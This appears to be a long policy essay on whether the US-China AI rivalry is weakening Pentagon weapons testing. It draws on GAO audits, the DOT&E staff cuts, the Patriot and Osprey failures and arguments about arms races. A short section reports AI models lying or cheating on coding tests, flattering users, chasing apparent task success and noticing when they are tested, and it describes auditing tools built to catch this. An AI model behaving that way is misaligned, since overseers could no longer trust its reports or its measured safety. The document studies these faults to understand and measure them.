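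The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found plenty of evidence for this complaint. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that the Pentagon expected its major programs to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, compared with about 10 years in 2019, shortly before a reform meant to speed up delivery. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers had usually waited for a signed final report before sharing their findings, so engineers heard about faults late. However, each weekly update can introduce new faults, which is a reason to build tests that run automatically on every version rather than to test less.

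Some people who favour speed also argue that a country with a comfortable lead can be careful later. The two-team race model partly supports them, since a wider gap lets the leader choose more safety. But the leader has to give up some of its lead to do the testing, and Hegseth does not say when that would happen. He writes that the race will last "for the foreseeable future" and that the United States is already ahead in adopting military AI, so if a lead gives a country time for safety, the department has some of that time now.

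### Which failures an armed force can learn from

Learning from failure works well when failures are frequent and people can correct them. Suppose 300,000 of the people with access to GenAI.mil ask it one question a day, and a fault makes it give a wrong travel allowance once in every 10,000 answers. Users will run into the fault about 30 times on the first day. A test team would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to rule out the fault, and users ask that many questions in about an hour of a working day. Clerks correct the wrong figures and the developer fixes the software, so eight months of trials would have been a waste.

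Suppose a weapon fires on the wrong target once in 1,000 engagements, and the whole force uses it 20 times a month. The first such error will come after about four years on average. The weapon has a 79% chance of getting through its first year without one, which might falsely reassure a commander. When the error comes, it may kill a busload of civilians or a friendly aircrew, and no update can reverse that. Every unit has the same software, so the same conditions could set off the fault in several places before anyone fixes it.

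Crews in combat can rarely inspect what they hit, so a unit may not find out that its weapon made a mistake. Field use is a test only if someone records the results. GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Courtney adds that the monthly reports Hegseth ordered focus on new capabilities and neglect systems already in service whose performance is slipping.

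The same model can be used for office work and as part of a weapon. A wrong summary of routine reports does little harm until a planner uses it to choose targets, and Claude helped rank targets in the Iran campaign. The 30-day rule treats both uses the same way.

Courtney proposes matching the checks to the stakes:

- Chatbots and other office tools would go through an automated check within 72 hours.
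- Aids to logistics, maintenance and intelligence analysis would get a 15-day review, in which one service builds on another's certification.
- Autonomous weapons and targeting systems would need the full body of evidence that the Pentagon's 2024 testing manual calls for, with no fixed deadline.

This would let the department keep to 30 days for most of its software. The difficult cases are in the middle group, since an intelligence aid may influence whom a commander attacks.

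An armed force can also gain field experience without accepting the worst risks. It could run a new targeting system alongside the crew for some months, with no power to fire, and compare its choices with theirs. That would show how the system copes with real radar tracks and jamming, but not how far a tired crew would trust it once it could fire.

### Whether testing causes the delay

GAO thinks weapons programs often run late because they start with unrealistic plans, though their managers often blame testing. These plans tend to include optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will do in tests, so costs rise and schedules slip when tests late in the program reveal faults. GAO compares testing to the canary in a coal mine, because it warns of problems that already exist. If the Pentagon dropped a test, the weapon would still have the fault when troops used it.

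GAO had earlier studied how leading companies develop complicated products that combine hardware and software. These companies work in short cycles. They build a first version that customers would find useful, test it, ask users about it and improve it. For weapons, GAO recommends bringing testers in while officials are still planning how to buy the system, and combining developmental with operational testing. It also wants testers to have the designers' digital twin, a virtual copy of the system for running many trials cheaply, and wants troops to give feedback throughout.

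The Pentagon's policies already include some of these practices for software and urgent purchases, but largely omit them for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending. GAO found no evidence that the eight programs it examined had used the practices. The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

GAO and Hegseth want several of the same things, including short cycles and early user feedback. But they disagree about testing, which GAO counts as part of each cycle and Hegseth lists among the blockers. The Pentagon used to argue that taking care would speed up adoption. According to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI said that trust in a system's accuracy would overcome people's hesitation to use it.

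GAO's evidence is limited because it comes from comparing the Pentagon with successful companies, which have no enemy trying to defeat their products. Nobody has run similar weapons programs with early and late testing to see which finish first. Early testing also doesn't remove the conflict with speed. It catches common faults while they are cheap to fix, but showing that a finished weapon almost never attacks the wrong target still takes thousands of trials, and a rival can use that time.

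Some of the delay comes from paperwork and repeated work. Courtney reports that the armed services routinely take three to six months, or longer, to authorize software to run on their networks. The Army may need a separate approval for each setting where it uses the same tool. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force tool that predicts engine failures for use on ship turbines, its testers would start again and wouldn't have to look at the Air Force's results. They would need some new trials because ships differ from aircraft, but shared standards of evidence could spare them the rest.

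### Orders since January

Hegseth's memorandum appears to remain in force, and GAO described it in October 2026 as the latest of the department's AI policies. Its 30-day rule has been hard to implement. In April, Courtney judged that existing approval processes could not meet it, and that the Barrier Removal Board would not solve the problem because it deals with obstacles one at a time after they arise. Courtney suggests approving a whole platform, such as GenAI.mil, so that new models can run on it without a fresh authorization. This would save months, but users would learn little from the platform's approval about how a new model will behave.

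*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper 2026) reports on a later instruction that took effect on 8 September and requires more checking. Before deploying an AI-enabled capability, each organization in the department must verify that the capability performs well enough and that known risks have been addressed. It must then monitor performance in use. A human must approve any changes that AI writes to safety-critical software. But each organization decides what its own uses require, and the department ranks many of their AI projects partly by speed.

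Congress has asked for a more uniform approach in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which requires a team from across the department to write a framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures. Courtney gives the framework's deadline as June 2027, well after the January memorandum's projects were due to show results.

The offices that would do this work are short-staffed. The office that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). In June, GAO warned that fielding weapons faster could outpace DOT&E, the operational testing office, which has lost staff (Defense News, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*).

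Drones have received the most new orders. In July, Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). An October directive aimed to speed up defences against drones, and a spokesperson said the task force in charge would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, 2026).

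The largest proposal is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. It would bring the military's scattered drone work under one four-star headquarters, and each service would set up its own branch (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A planning team called Project Agincourt is trying out what Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition", which links troops directly with entrepreneurs and moves money and decisions closer to the front. That could give developers the quick user feedback that both he and GAO want.

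The team aims to have the command working by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists the main deadlines from a memo of 30 November. They cover career paths for robotics specialists, talks with Congress about the command's power to buy equipment, and the choice of a commander, but none of them concerns testing. Congress could attach testing conditions when it grants the new powers, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if no law passes. Existing law would still require operational tests for major weapons programs, but it might not require them for cheap drones that the command buys in small batches.

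## The case that the danger is overstated

Troops want drones that work and companies want to keep their customers, so both have a reason to want operational tests even where no law requires them. Some analysts therefore think competition protects testing more than it harms it. Others accept that a race would be dangerous but deny that the United States and China are running one. Either group could be right even if the other is wrong.

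### Whether companies compete to be safer

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that rivalry among AI companies has made their models better behaved, because companies in a hurry to release models have a strong incentive to build better tools for finding and fixing misbehaviour. One such tool is Petri, an AI auditor that draws a model into long, realistic exchanges and tries to get it to deceive, flatter, sabotage or help with misuse. A second model scores the result, which gives engineers a number to improve.

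The measured alignment of AI models improved quickly in 2025. Early that year, some of the newest models lied or cheated on programming tests, which worried Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned than the models the company had released in May, and that Opus 4.5 was better again in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Simple fixes often worked. For one kind of misbehaviour, adding some training examples and tasks brought the rate close to zero.

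Models improved while companies were competing, but that does not show that competition caused the improvement. The same engineers might have fixed the same faults at a company with no rivals. Elon Musk's xAI faced the same competition, and Rinehart calls its record "a different story altogether".

Competition should help most with faults that paying users notice. A programmer will drop an assistant that pretends its code works. Gleave (2025) noted in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that deception, flattery and similar faults had become severe enough to force developers to withdraw models. Users have more trouble spotting work that only looks finished. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes current models as pursuing something like apparent success at a task. If buyers also judge by appearances, competition will reward this behavior.

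A model may also score well because it has noticed it is being tested. Leike's team found some training data that was making Opus 4.5 better at noticing tests, and removed it. The finished model noticed tests less and misbehaved less, so Leike thinks such awareness explains little of the improvement, at least in Anthropic's models. But Leike says alignment is still "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly concludes that alignment has improved with capability, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

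Rinehart draws on Aaron Wildavsky, who wrote that societies have to search for safety by trial and error, because nobody knows in advance which precautions will work. Trial and error suits chatbots better than weapons, whose rare failures can kill. Rinehart also concedes that the improvement may not continue in much more capable models.

If competition is the cause, companies whose models do badly in these audits should lose customers to those whose models do well. Rinehart's argument would be weaker if xAI gained customers despite keeping its poor record, or if scores worsened as rivals released models closer together.

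### Armed forces as customers

Soldiers whose lives depend on a weapon have more reason than most users to want it tested. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, agrees that armed forces have strong institutional reasons to field robust and secure systems. Military specifications often make equipment tougher than the commercial equivalent, even if that makes it bigger, heavier or harder to use.

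But armed forces also tolerate accidents that would ruin an airline, and Scharre calls this "business as usual". Accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, and accidents of all kinds caused nearly a third of deaths in the forces.

The V-22 Osprey, which tilts its rotors to fly like a helicopter or a plane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, in which a descending rotor sinks into its own turbulent air and loses lift. Vortex ring state later caused the April 2000 crash, which killed 19 of the 30. The program manager said meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could. The Marines who would fly in the Osprey surely wanted it to work, but they did not set the schedule.

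The U.S. Navy's submarine force does much better. Scharre credits its extremely low accident rate to rigorous procedures, such as the SUBSAFE safety program. Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents, though their crews presumably wanted safe submarines just as much. Demand for reliable equipment seems to protect testing only when someone who wants that reliability can delay the program.

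If military demand protects testing, bad test results should regularly delay or stop programs. The argument would fail if forces often fielded systems despite serious faults that testers had reported, or fielded them before testers had checked for such faults. The Osprey is one case against the argument, and it occurred in peacetime, when no rival was close to catching up.

### Why safety pays in aviation

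Commercial aviation is fiercely competitive and has an excellent safety record. The risk of dying as a passenger on an American airline is now below 1 in 98 million, according to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025).

Will Hunt's 2020 study *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* examined whether competition would lead the aviation industry to rush AI into aircraft. Hunt interviewed practitioners and found little evidence that it would, as Gupta (2020) reports in *Research summary*. Companies were using automation to predict maintenance needs, plan routes and support decisions, but were not giving it full control of a flight. They invested in testing without being prompted, even though airlines had very thin profit margins. Hunt's preliminary finding was that military aviation was even more cautious.

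One reason is that plane crashes are widely publicized. Gupta writes that the 737 MAX crashes brought Boeing massive fines, lost contracts and lasting damage to its reputation. Crashes also hurt the rest of the industry, because frightened passengers may stop flying altogether. Aviation companies therefore discourage one another from competing on safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus retracted it.

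Regulators also make it hard to gain from rushing. Certification is long and costly, and companies hesitate to sell automation for critical tasks until the rules are in place. Aircraft can cross borders only if countries accept one another's safety approvals, so a manufacturer would gain little from finding one lax regulator.

Aviation is unusually good at sharing information about near misses. Anyone working in the American aviation system can report a hazard anonymously and without punishment. Safety scientists pool the reports and look for warning signs, so airlines can learn from each other's mistakes before there is a crash.

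Even so, these conditions did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing had launched the aircraft to compete with a new Airbus model, and its worst penalties came only after two crashes had killed 346 people. Aviation's good record also offers little evidence about how to make AI safe in flight control, since the industry had mostly kept AI out of that job. The record supports a narrower conclusion, that competitors can hold back when rushing would hurt them badly. Even that would be in doubt if aviation regulators began to loosen certification to help their own manufacturers catch a foreign rival, and the manufacturers took advantage of it.

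### What buyers cannot see

Few of these conditions hold for AI. Askell and colleagues note that markets reward safety when buyers know how safe a product is, but that buyers of complex AI systems mostly don't know. Suppose one system fails once in 1,000 uses and a safer rival fails once in 10,000. A buyer who tries each 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure from either. Unless the buyer has other evidence, the safer system's maker gains no sales advantage from the tenfold reliability it paid for, and may lose the sale if the extra testing raised its price.

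If a buyer waits for failures to turn up in use, some will already have caused harm. The developer may not know how safe its system is either. Askell and colleagues point out that a company overconfident about its product will spend too little on safety even if customers would gladly pay for more.

Much of the harm can also fall on people who didn't buy the product. A car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its driver. Suppose a round of testing costs $2 million and would remove a 50% chance of a $10 million accident. The testing is worth $5 million in total. But if outsiders would bear nine-tenths of the loss, it is worth only $500,000 to the buyer, who won't pay for it. Liability law can close some of this gap by making companies pay the victims, but no company can pay for more damage than its assets and insurance cover.

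Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also have a reason to reach the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers have raised the "bottom" to a level most people accept. If so, pharmaceuticals and aviation are good evidence that safety can survive competition under strict rules, but poor evidence that it would survive without them.

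Weapons meet these conditions less well than consumer products do. The armed force that buys a weapon often also tests it and investigates its failures, and may keep the results secret. The people a faulty weapon kills may be foreigners with no way to sue. An airline's aircraft fly every day, while an air-defence system may spend most of its service life without facing a real attack. Scharre argues that armed forces are often slow to adapt because they lack the direct feedback that a market gives companies. Without that feedback, they may also fail to notice that a weapon is faulty.

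### Whether military spending shows an arms race

Scharre mainly argues that no AI arms race exists. He says AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, so a country can adopt it without arming. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more countries at once, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic politics. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10%, sometimes 20 to 25%.

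The United States and China arguably meet the conditions on capabilities and policies, but in 2021 they did not meet the one on spending. That year, Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Private companies were investing much more in AI, but mostly not in weapons.

Total American and Chinese military spending still grew too slowly in 2025 to meet Wallace's threshold. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, found that American spending fell by 7.5% after inflation, mainly because the Pentagon received no new money for military aid abroad. China's spending rose by 7.4%, its largest increase in a decade. Between 2016 and 2025, Chinese spending grew by an average of about 5.5% a year and American spending by about 1.2%. Some European countries were well past the threshold, with growth of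 24% in Germany and 23% in Poland.

The Pentagon then requested $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, 42% more than the previous year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and tests drones and the software that coordinates them. That was about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received in fiscal 2026. But Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) explains that all but $1 billion of the money requested for the group depended on Congress passing a separate budget bill.

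That now looks unlikely. In November, Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said that Congress was out of time for the separate bill and that the total would probably be closer to $1 trillion (Beinart 2026, *Coons*). That would mean little or no growth, since the 42% comparison implies about $1.06 trillion for fiscal 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill, summarised in *Defense, 2027*, would provide nearly $1.1 trillion and add $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. That is a small fraction of the request but more than 13 times what the group received the year before.

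The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes the draft bill's total as the largest annual discretionary investment in defence in American history, adjusted for inflation. But it also puts defence at 3.22% of national income, substantially less than the Cold War average.

Spending on AI itself is harder to track. The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget request gave autonomy its own section for the first time, at $13.4 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. Most of that was for drones and other vehicles, with $1.2 billion for the software and other technology that connects them. Scharre's $5 billion covered AI research, so we can't calculate a growth rate from the two figures.

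Scharre's claim would be wrong if American and Chinese defence spending both grew by more than 10% a year for several years because each government was responding to the other. A single American budget request is far from meeting that test, especially as Congress seems unwilling to fund most of the increase. But a narrower race might not show up in total spending. One of Scharre's classic examples, the contest between Britain and Germany before the First World War, was over warships. A similar contest over drones could take place without any growth in the overall defence budget, and outsiders can only estimate even China's total spending.

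### A contest with no finish line

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reject the idea of a race on other grounds. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, they argue that a race needs a finish line. The space race had one, landing on the Moon, but they argue that countries will keep adding to their military AI indefinitely and that a temporary lead brings only small rewards. In their view, a country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission.

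Leads in AI also tend to be short because knowledge spreads. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Some companies also train their models on a rival's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a country that speeds up may speed up its rival too.

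They admit that leads in stealth aircraft and in machines for making advanced chips have lasted for decades. Those leads depend on factories and manufacturing skills, which are harder to copy than software. They also say an American lead in AI is worth having, as a lead would be in any competitive industry, but they object to treating it as so valuable that ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer applies.

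If leads are short, a state loses less by coming second, so it gives up less by testing. But leaks also keep rivals close together, and in the two-team race model, a smaller gap means the leader can take fewer precautions without being overtaken. Arbel and Tokson's argument therefore supports testing only if the smaller benefit of winning matters more than the narrower gap. It probably does for office software, but it may not for a weapon, because a war could start while an army is four months behind.

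Arbel and Tokson consider whether a lead might last if AI became good enough at research to improve itself. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader until others catch up. Leike wrote in January 2026 that this self-improvement had begun, and that Claude was writing almost all of the research code for Anthropic's alignment work. If one country's lead kept widening for several years as AI took over more of the research, that would be strong evidence against Arbel and Tokson's account.

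They would still advise against racing. If a country deployed an AI far more capable than people before anyone knew how to align it, the country would endanger itself as well as its rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that China and the United States both have a vital interest in preventing a race to build such a system.

### How belief in a race can produce one

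Although Scharre thinks there is no arms race, he fears that armed forces will cut testing because they believe there is one. Officials have to act on what they think a rival is doing, as American leaders did when they built missiles to close a gap that did not exist.

Suppose an air-defence commander is deciding whether to test a radar classifier for eight more months. The trials would save 15 lives on average by catching faults. Delaying the system would lead to 40 deaths if the enemy fielded something similar in that time, and none otherwise. She should test if she thinks the chance of the enemy doing so is below 37.5%. If her intelligence staff put it at 30%, she runs the trials. If a year of speeches about a race has led them to put it at 50%, she fields the system now, even though the enemy's program is the same.

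The enemy may then see the new system in service and hurry its own. Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. They also think it gives AI companies that neglect safety a "convenient alibi". Without the metaphor, they expect that companies would still compete but would take more time over tests and safeguards, if only to avoid lawsuits. Their view is closer to Rinehart's than their conclusions suggest, since both expect ordinary commercial motives to produce some care.

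Politicians use the arms-race story to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes it as a political tool that limits rules at home and reduces international initiatives to weak statements of principle. One of its examples is Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules. President Trump's AI plan of the same year, titled "Winning the Race", called for removing barriers to innovation.

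If beliefs about AI competition are part of what weakens safety testing, a government could protect testing by changing those beliefs, without first getting its rival's agreement. Scharre advises states to avoid talking of an "AI arms race" and to explain publicly why safe systems matter. For companies, Askell and colleagues similarly suggest correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development. Better intelligence about a rival's real progress would also help. Scharre recognizes that officials resist his advice because those trying to speed up a slow bureaucracy do not want to describe AI as immature or unreliable, and because talk of a race gets attention.

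Reassurance protects people only when it is accurate. If the chance that the enemy will field its system is 50%, a commander who is told it is 30% will run the trials and lose five more lives on average than if she had fielded her own system at once. Officials who play down a real threat in order to protect testing may also find that nobody believes them the next time.

Neither Scharre nor Arbel and Tokson compare testing before and after leaders began to talk of a race, so the size of the effect on testing is unknown. If it is large, test schedules should shrink when leaders talk up a rival and recover when they stop, even if the rival's actual progress has not changed. Schedules that stayed the same through years of such talk would be evidence against a large effect. Some programs also cut tests with no rival in mind, as the Osprey program did when it skipped 70 tests, and calmer speeches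 about China would not prevent cuts of that kind.

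## What has happened to testing in armed forces

The Pentagon has lost much of its capacity to oversee weapons testing since May 2025, when Hegseth ordered deep cuts to DOT&E, the independent office for operational testing. The cuts are well documented, but it is harder to show that rivalry with China caused them or that any faulty weapon has reached troops as a result. Armed forces have often fielded weapons too early in the past, but only sometimes because they feared a rival.

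### Weapons that reached the front too early

Germany released chlorine gas at Ypres in April 1915, and Britain responded with its own at Loos five months later. The wind was weak on the morning of the British attack, and in places the gas drifted back into the British trenches. It injured more than 2,000 British soldiers, though few of them died. Commanders released the gas despite the weak wind because they were due to attack alongside the French. Competition with Germany clearly hurried them, but more trials would have taught them little, since they already knew the weapon depended on the wind.

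The Panther tank is a better example of skipped testing. Germany designed it in response to the Soviet T-34 and started production before engineers had fixed serious faults in the engine and drivetrain. Hitler put off the 1943 offensive at Kursk partly to wait for it. About 200 Panthers took part, and within a week breakdowns, mines and enemy fire had put most of them out of action.

The American failures that led to DOT&E had more mixed causes. In a letter to Hegseth published by the U.S. Senate (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross write that Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. M16s jammed in Vietnam partly because the Army had changed the gunpowder without properly testing the new kind in the rifle. The Army made this mistake through carelessness, not in response to an enemy advance.

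The Sergeant York was a radar-guided gun meant to protect tanks from Soviet aircraft and helicopters. The Army was in a hurry and ordered production before it finished testing. The Pentagon cancelled the gun in 1985 after further tests went badly, having spent about $1.8 billion on it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* traces the origin of DOT&E to another Army program, the Bradley troop carrier, whose test plan was incomplete until late in development. The Bradley could not meet its requirements for weight, crossing water and carrying soldiers.

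### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles and classifies them by how they fly. It can fire automatically or leave the decision to its crew. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. Between those incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that seemed to be targeting him, but nobody was hurt.

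A British military inquiry found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The classification criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were too broad for Iraq. The signal that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had probably failed. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew could not easily check what other units were seeing. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

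Testers had concentrated on ballistic missiles, which Patriot handled well in Iraq. But exercises had repeatedly shown that its friend-or-foe equipment performed badly. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote that it was puzzled nobody had fixed this. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for many years, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operational tests had also revealed the classification errors. The Army had neither fixed them in later software nor taught crews to expect them.

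No test had reproduced the scale of the war, in which about 60 batteries operated under a sky crowded with friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two shootdowns amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties. By the rule of three, testers would have needed about 60,000 friendly flights without a shootdown to rule out a rate that high, more than were flown in the whole campaign.

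More trials could not realistically have measured the danger, but acting on the faults already found might have reduced it. The United States was not racing a rival to field Patriot in 2003. The people who could have changed the software and the training either did not receive the warnings or were not persuaded by them.

### The order of May 2025

The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), which Hegseth signed on 27 May, limited the office to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. All the office's senior executives went on leave immediately. The office had seven days to end its support contracts, and then had to wait 60 days before it could ask for some contractors back.

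Accounts of the office's earlier size differ because they count different things. A defence official said it had 82 civilians and 12 military staff in post, or 94 people in all, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*. GAO counted 126 authorized civilian positions, filled or not. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of those positions were filled.

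That still leaves 24 civilians unaccounted for. GAO counted administrative staff, which the official may not have done, and some people may have left between the two counts. Depending on the baseline, Hegseth cut about half of the office's people or 76% of its authorized civilian positions.

Both baselines exclude contractors, who numbered between 100 and 200 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. DOT&E relied on them, especially the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, for much of its technical work. They helped design test programs that would yield useful results without using up the budget, and checked that the data supported the conclusions. Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, estimated the total loss at perhaps 250 testers and predicted that those who remained would "unquestionably fail at their mission".

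The office later won back some positions. GAO gives these figures for authorized civilian positions by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
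| Total of the areas listed | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May figures add up to 89 instead of 126. The other 37 positions may have belonged to two directorates that the office abolished, according to Military Times. One covered networks, space and missile defence, and the other covered strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. AI would most naturally have fallen under the second.

### What the auditors found

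DOT&E keeps a list of the programs whose testing it oversees. The list held between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs left because they had finished testing, and others because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. DOT&E removed still others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. Without a count for each reason, nobody outside the office can say how many of the 92 programs would have stayed on the list if DOT&E had kept its staff.

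The remaining staff still have more work than before the order, when there were about two listed programs for each authorized civilian position. With 173 programs, there were nearly six per position at the low point and almost four after the partial recovery. Action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had taken on extra programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They named electronic warfare as one area where the office now lacks knowledge. That gap is worrying for AI-guided weapons because an enemy will try to jam or deceive their sensors.

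Some of the damage came from how quickly the order took effect. The Institute for Defense Analyses held the Pentagon's raw test data, so when work under its contract stopped, action officers had trouble accessing the data for about two months. They also lost secure rooms for work on classified programs. The deputy directors had ranked roughly with two-star generals, which gave them some influence in disputes with the services. The office replaced them with more junior staff who also kept their existing jobs.

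GAO's most specific concern about speed is the middle tier of acquisition, a purchasing route that lets programs skip many of the usual steps so they can build prototypes or field equipment within a few years. Action officers fear that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests and live-fire tests, in which testers shoot at a system to see how well it protects its crew. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch these programs more closely. Military Times reports that by February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 such programs.

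The services have their own test organizations, which may have tested the other 95 or so programs thoroughly despite the low coverage. GAO measured independent oversight, not the number or quality of tests. Much of its evidence comes from staff who had just watched their colleagues lose their jobs, which may have affected their accounts, but they are also the people best placed to know which tests nobody is checking.

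GAO reported a higher risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" but did not identify a weapon that had done so. It is too early to be reassured by this, because weapons take years to move from testing into heavy use, and an office with fewer experts will document fewer faults even if the number of faults stays the same. Congress also gave DOT&E 60 days from the passage of the 2026 appropriations act to provide its own account of how the reorganization had affected testing, but had not received it by May.

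### How much of this rivalry explains

Hegseth's order does not mention China or any other rival. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered efficiency and fast deployment, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, told reporters that the changes would also give the services "greater trust" and help preserve America's "decisive advantage", which is the closest any of the official explanations comes to mentioning rivalry.

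Cost-cutting was part of the reason DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, lost three-quarters of its positions. According to Warren and Norcross, the Pentagon has acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had a role in the internal review. But the Pentagon aimed to reduce its overall civilian workforce by 5 to 8% that year, so savings alone do not explain the size of the cut at DOT&E.

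Friction within the Pentagon may explain some of the difference. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites anonymous sources who described long-standing tension between the services and DOT&E. They said the last straw was DOT&E's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the administration's planned $175 billion missile shield. "No testers, no failures," said Zacharias, who, like another former official, also suspected that the administration wanted to field Golden Dome very quickly.

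Some of the lost work may have been worth cutting. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, valued DOT&E's work but also called it burdensome and said that "scaling it back might make some sense" because its scope had grown over the years. Zacharias himself acknowledged that DOT&E did many things that nobody had formally assigned to it, such as promoting new testing methods. But the aim of removing duplication does little on its own to explain why the review left gaps in electronic warfare.

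The evidence that fear of China drove the cuts is mixed. If it had, one might expect the office to give up the most oversight where China is competing hardest. Space and cyber, two of the main areas of competition, instead recovered faster than most of the office, while land warfare still has about a quarter of its former positions. But the loss of the emerging technologies directorate is consistent with fear of China as a cause. Rivalry may also have made leaders want better oversight of space and cyber, where a hidden fault could be especially damaging.

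Hegseth's later statements fit the race argument better. In a November 2025 speech on weapons buying, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was accepting a greater chance that a program would go wrong in order to get equipment to troops sooner. His January 2026 memorandum on AI listed testing among the "blockers" to eliminate. Rivalry therefore explains the department's direction since late 2025 reasonably well. It was at most one of several motives for the May order, and the others might have led to a similar cut without it.

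### The requirements that still stand

Hegseth's order told DOT&E to keep meeting its legal duties. The director must approve test plans and report results for programs that will cost more than $525 million to develop or $3 billion to buy, in 2020 dollars, as Albon explains. Many AI-enabled weapons will fall below those thresholds. An order for 20,000 drones at $50,000 each, for example, would cost $1 billion. Programs on the fast route can escape the requirement even if they cost more, because the law does not count them as major programs. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether to name them explicitly.

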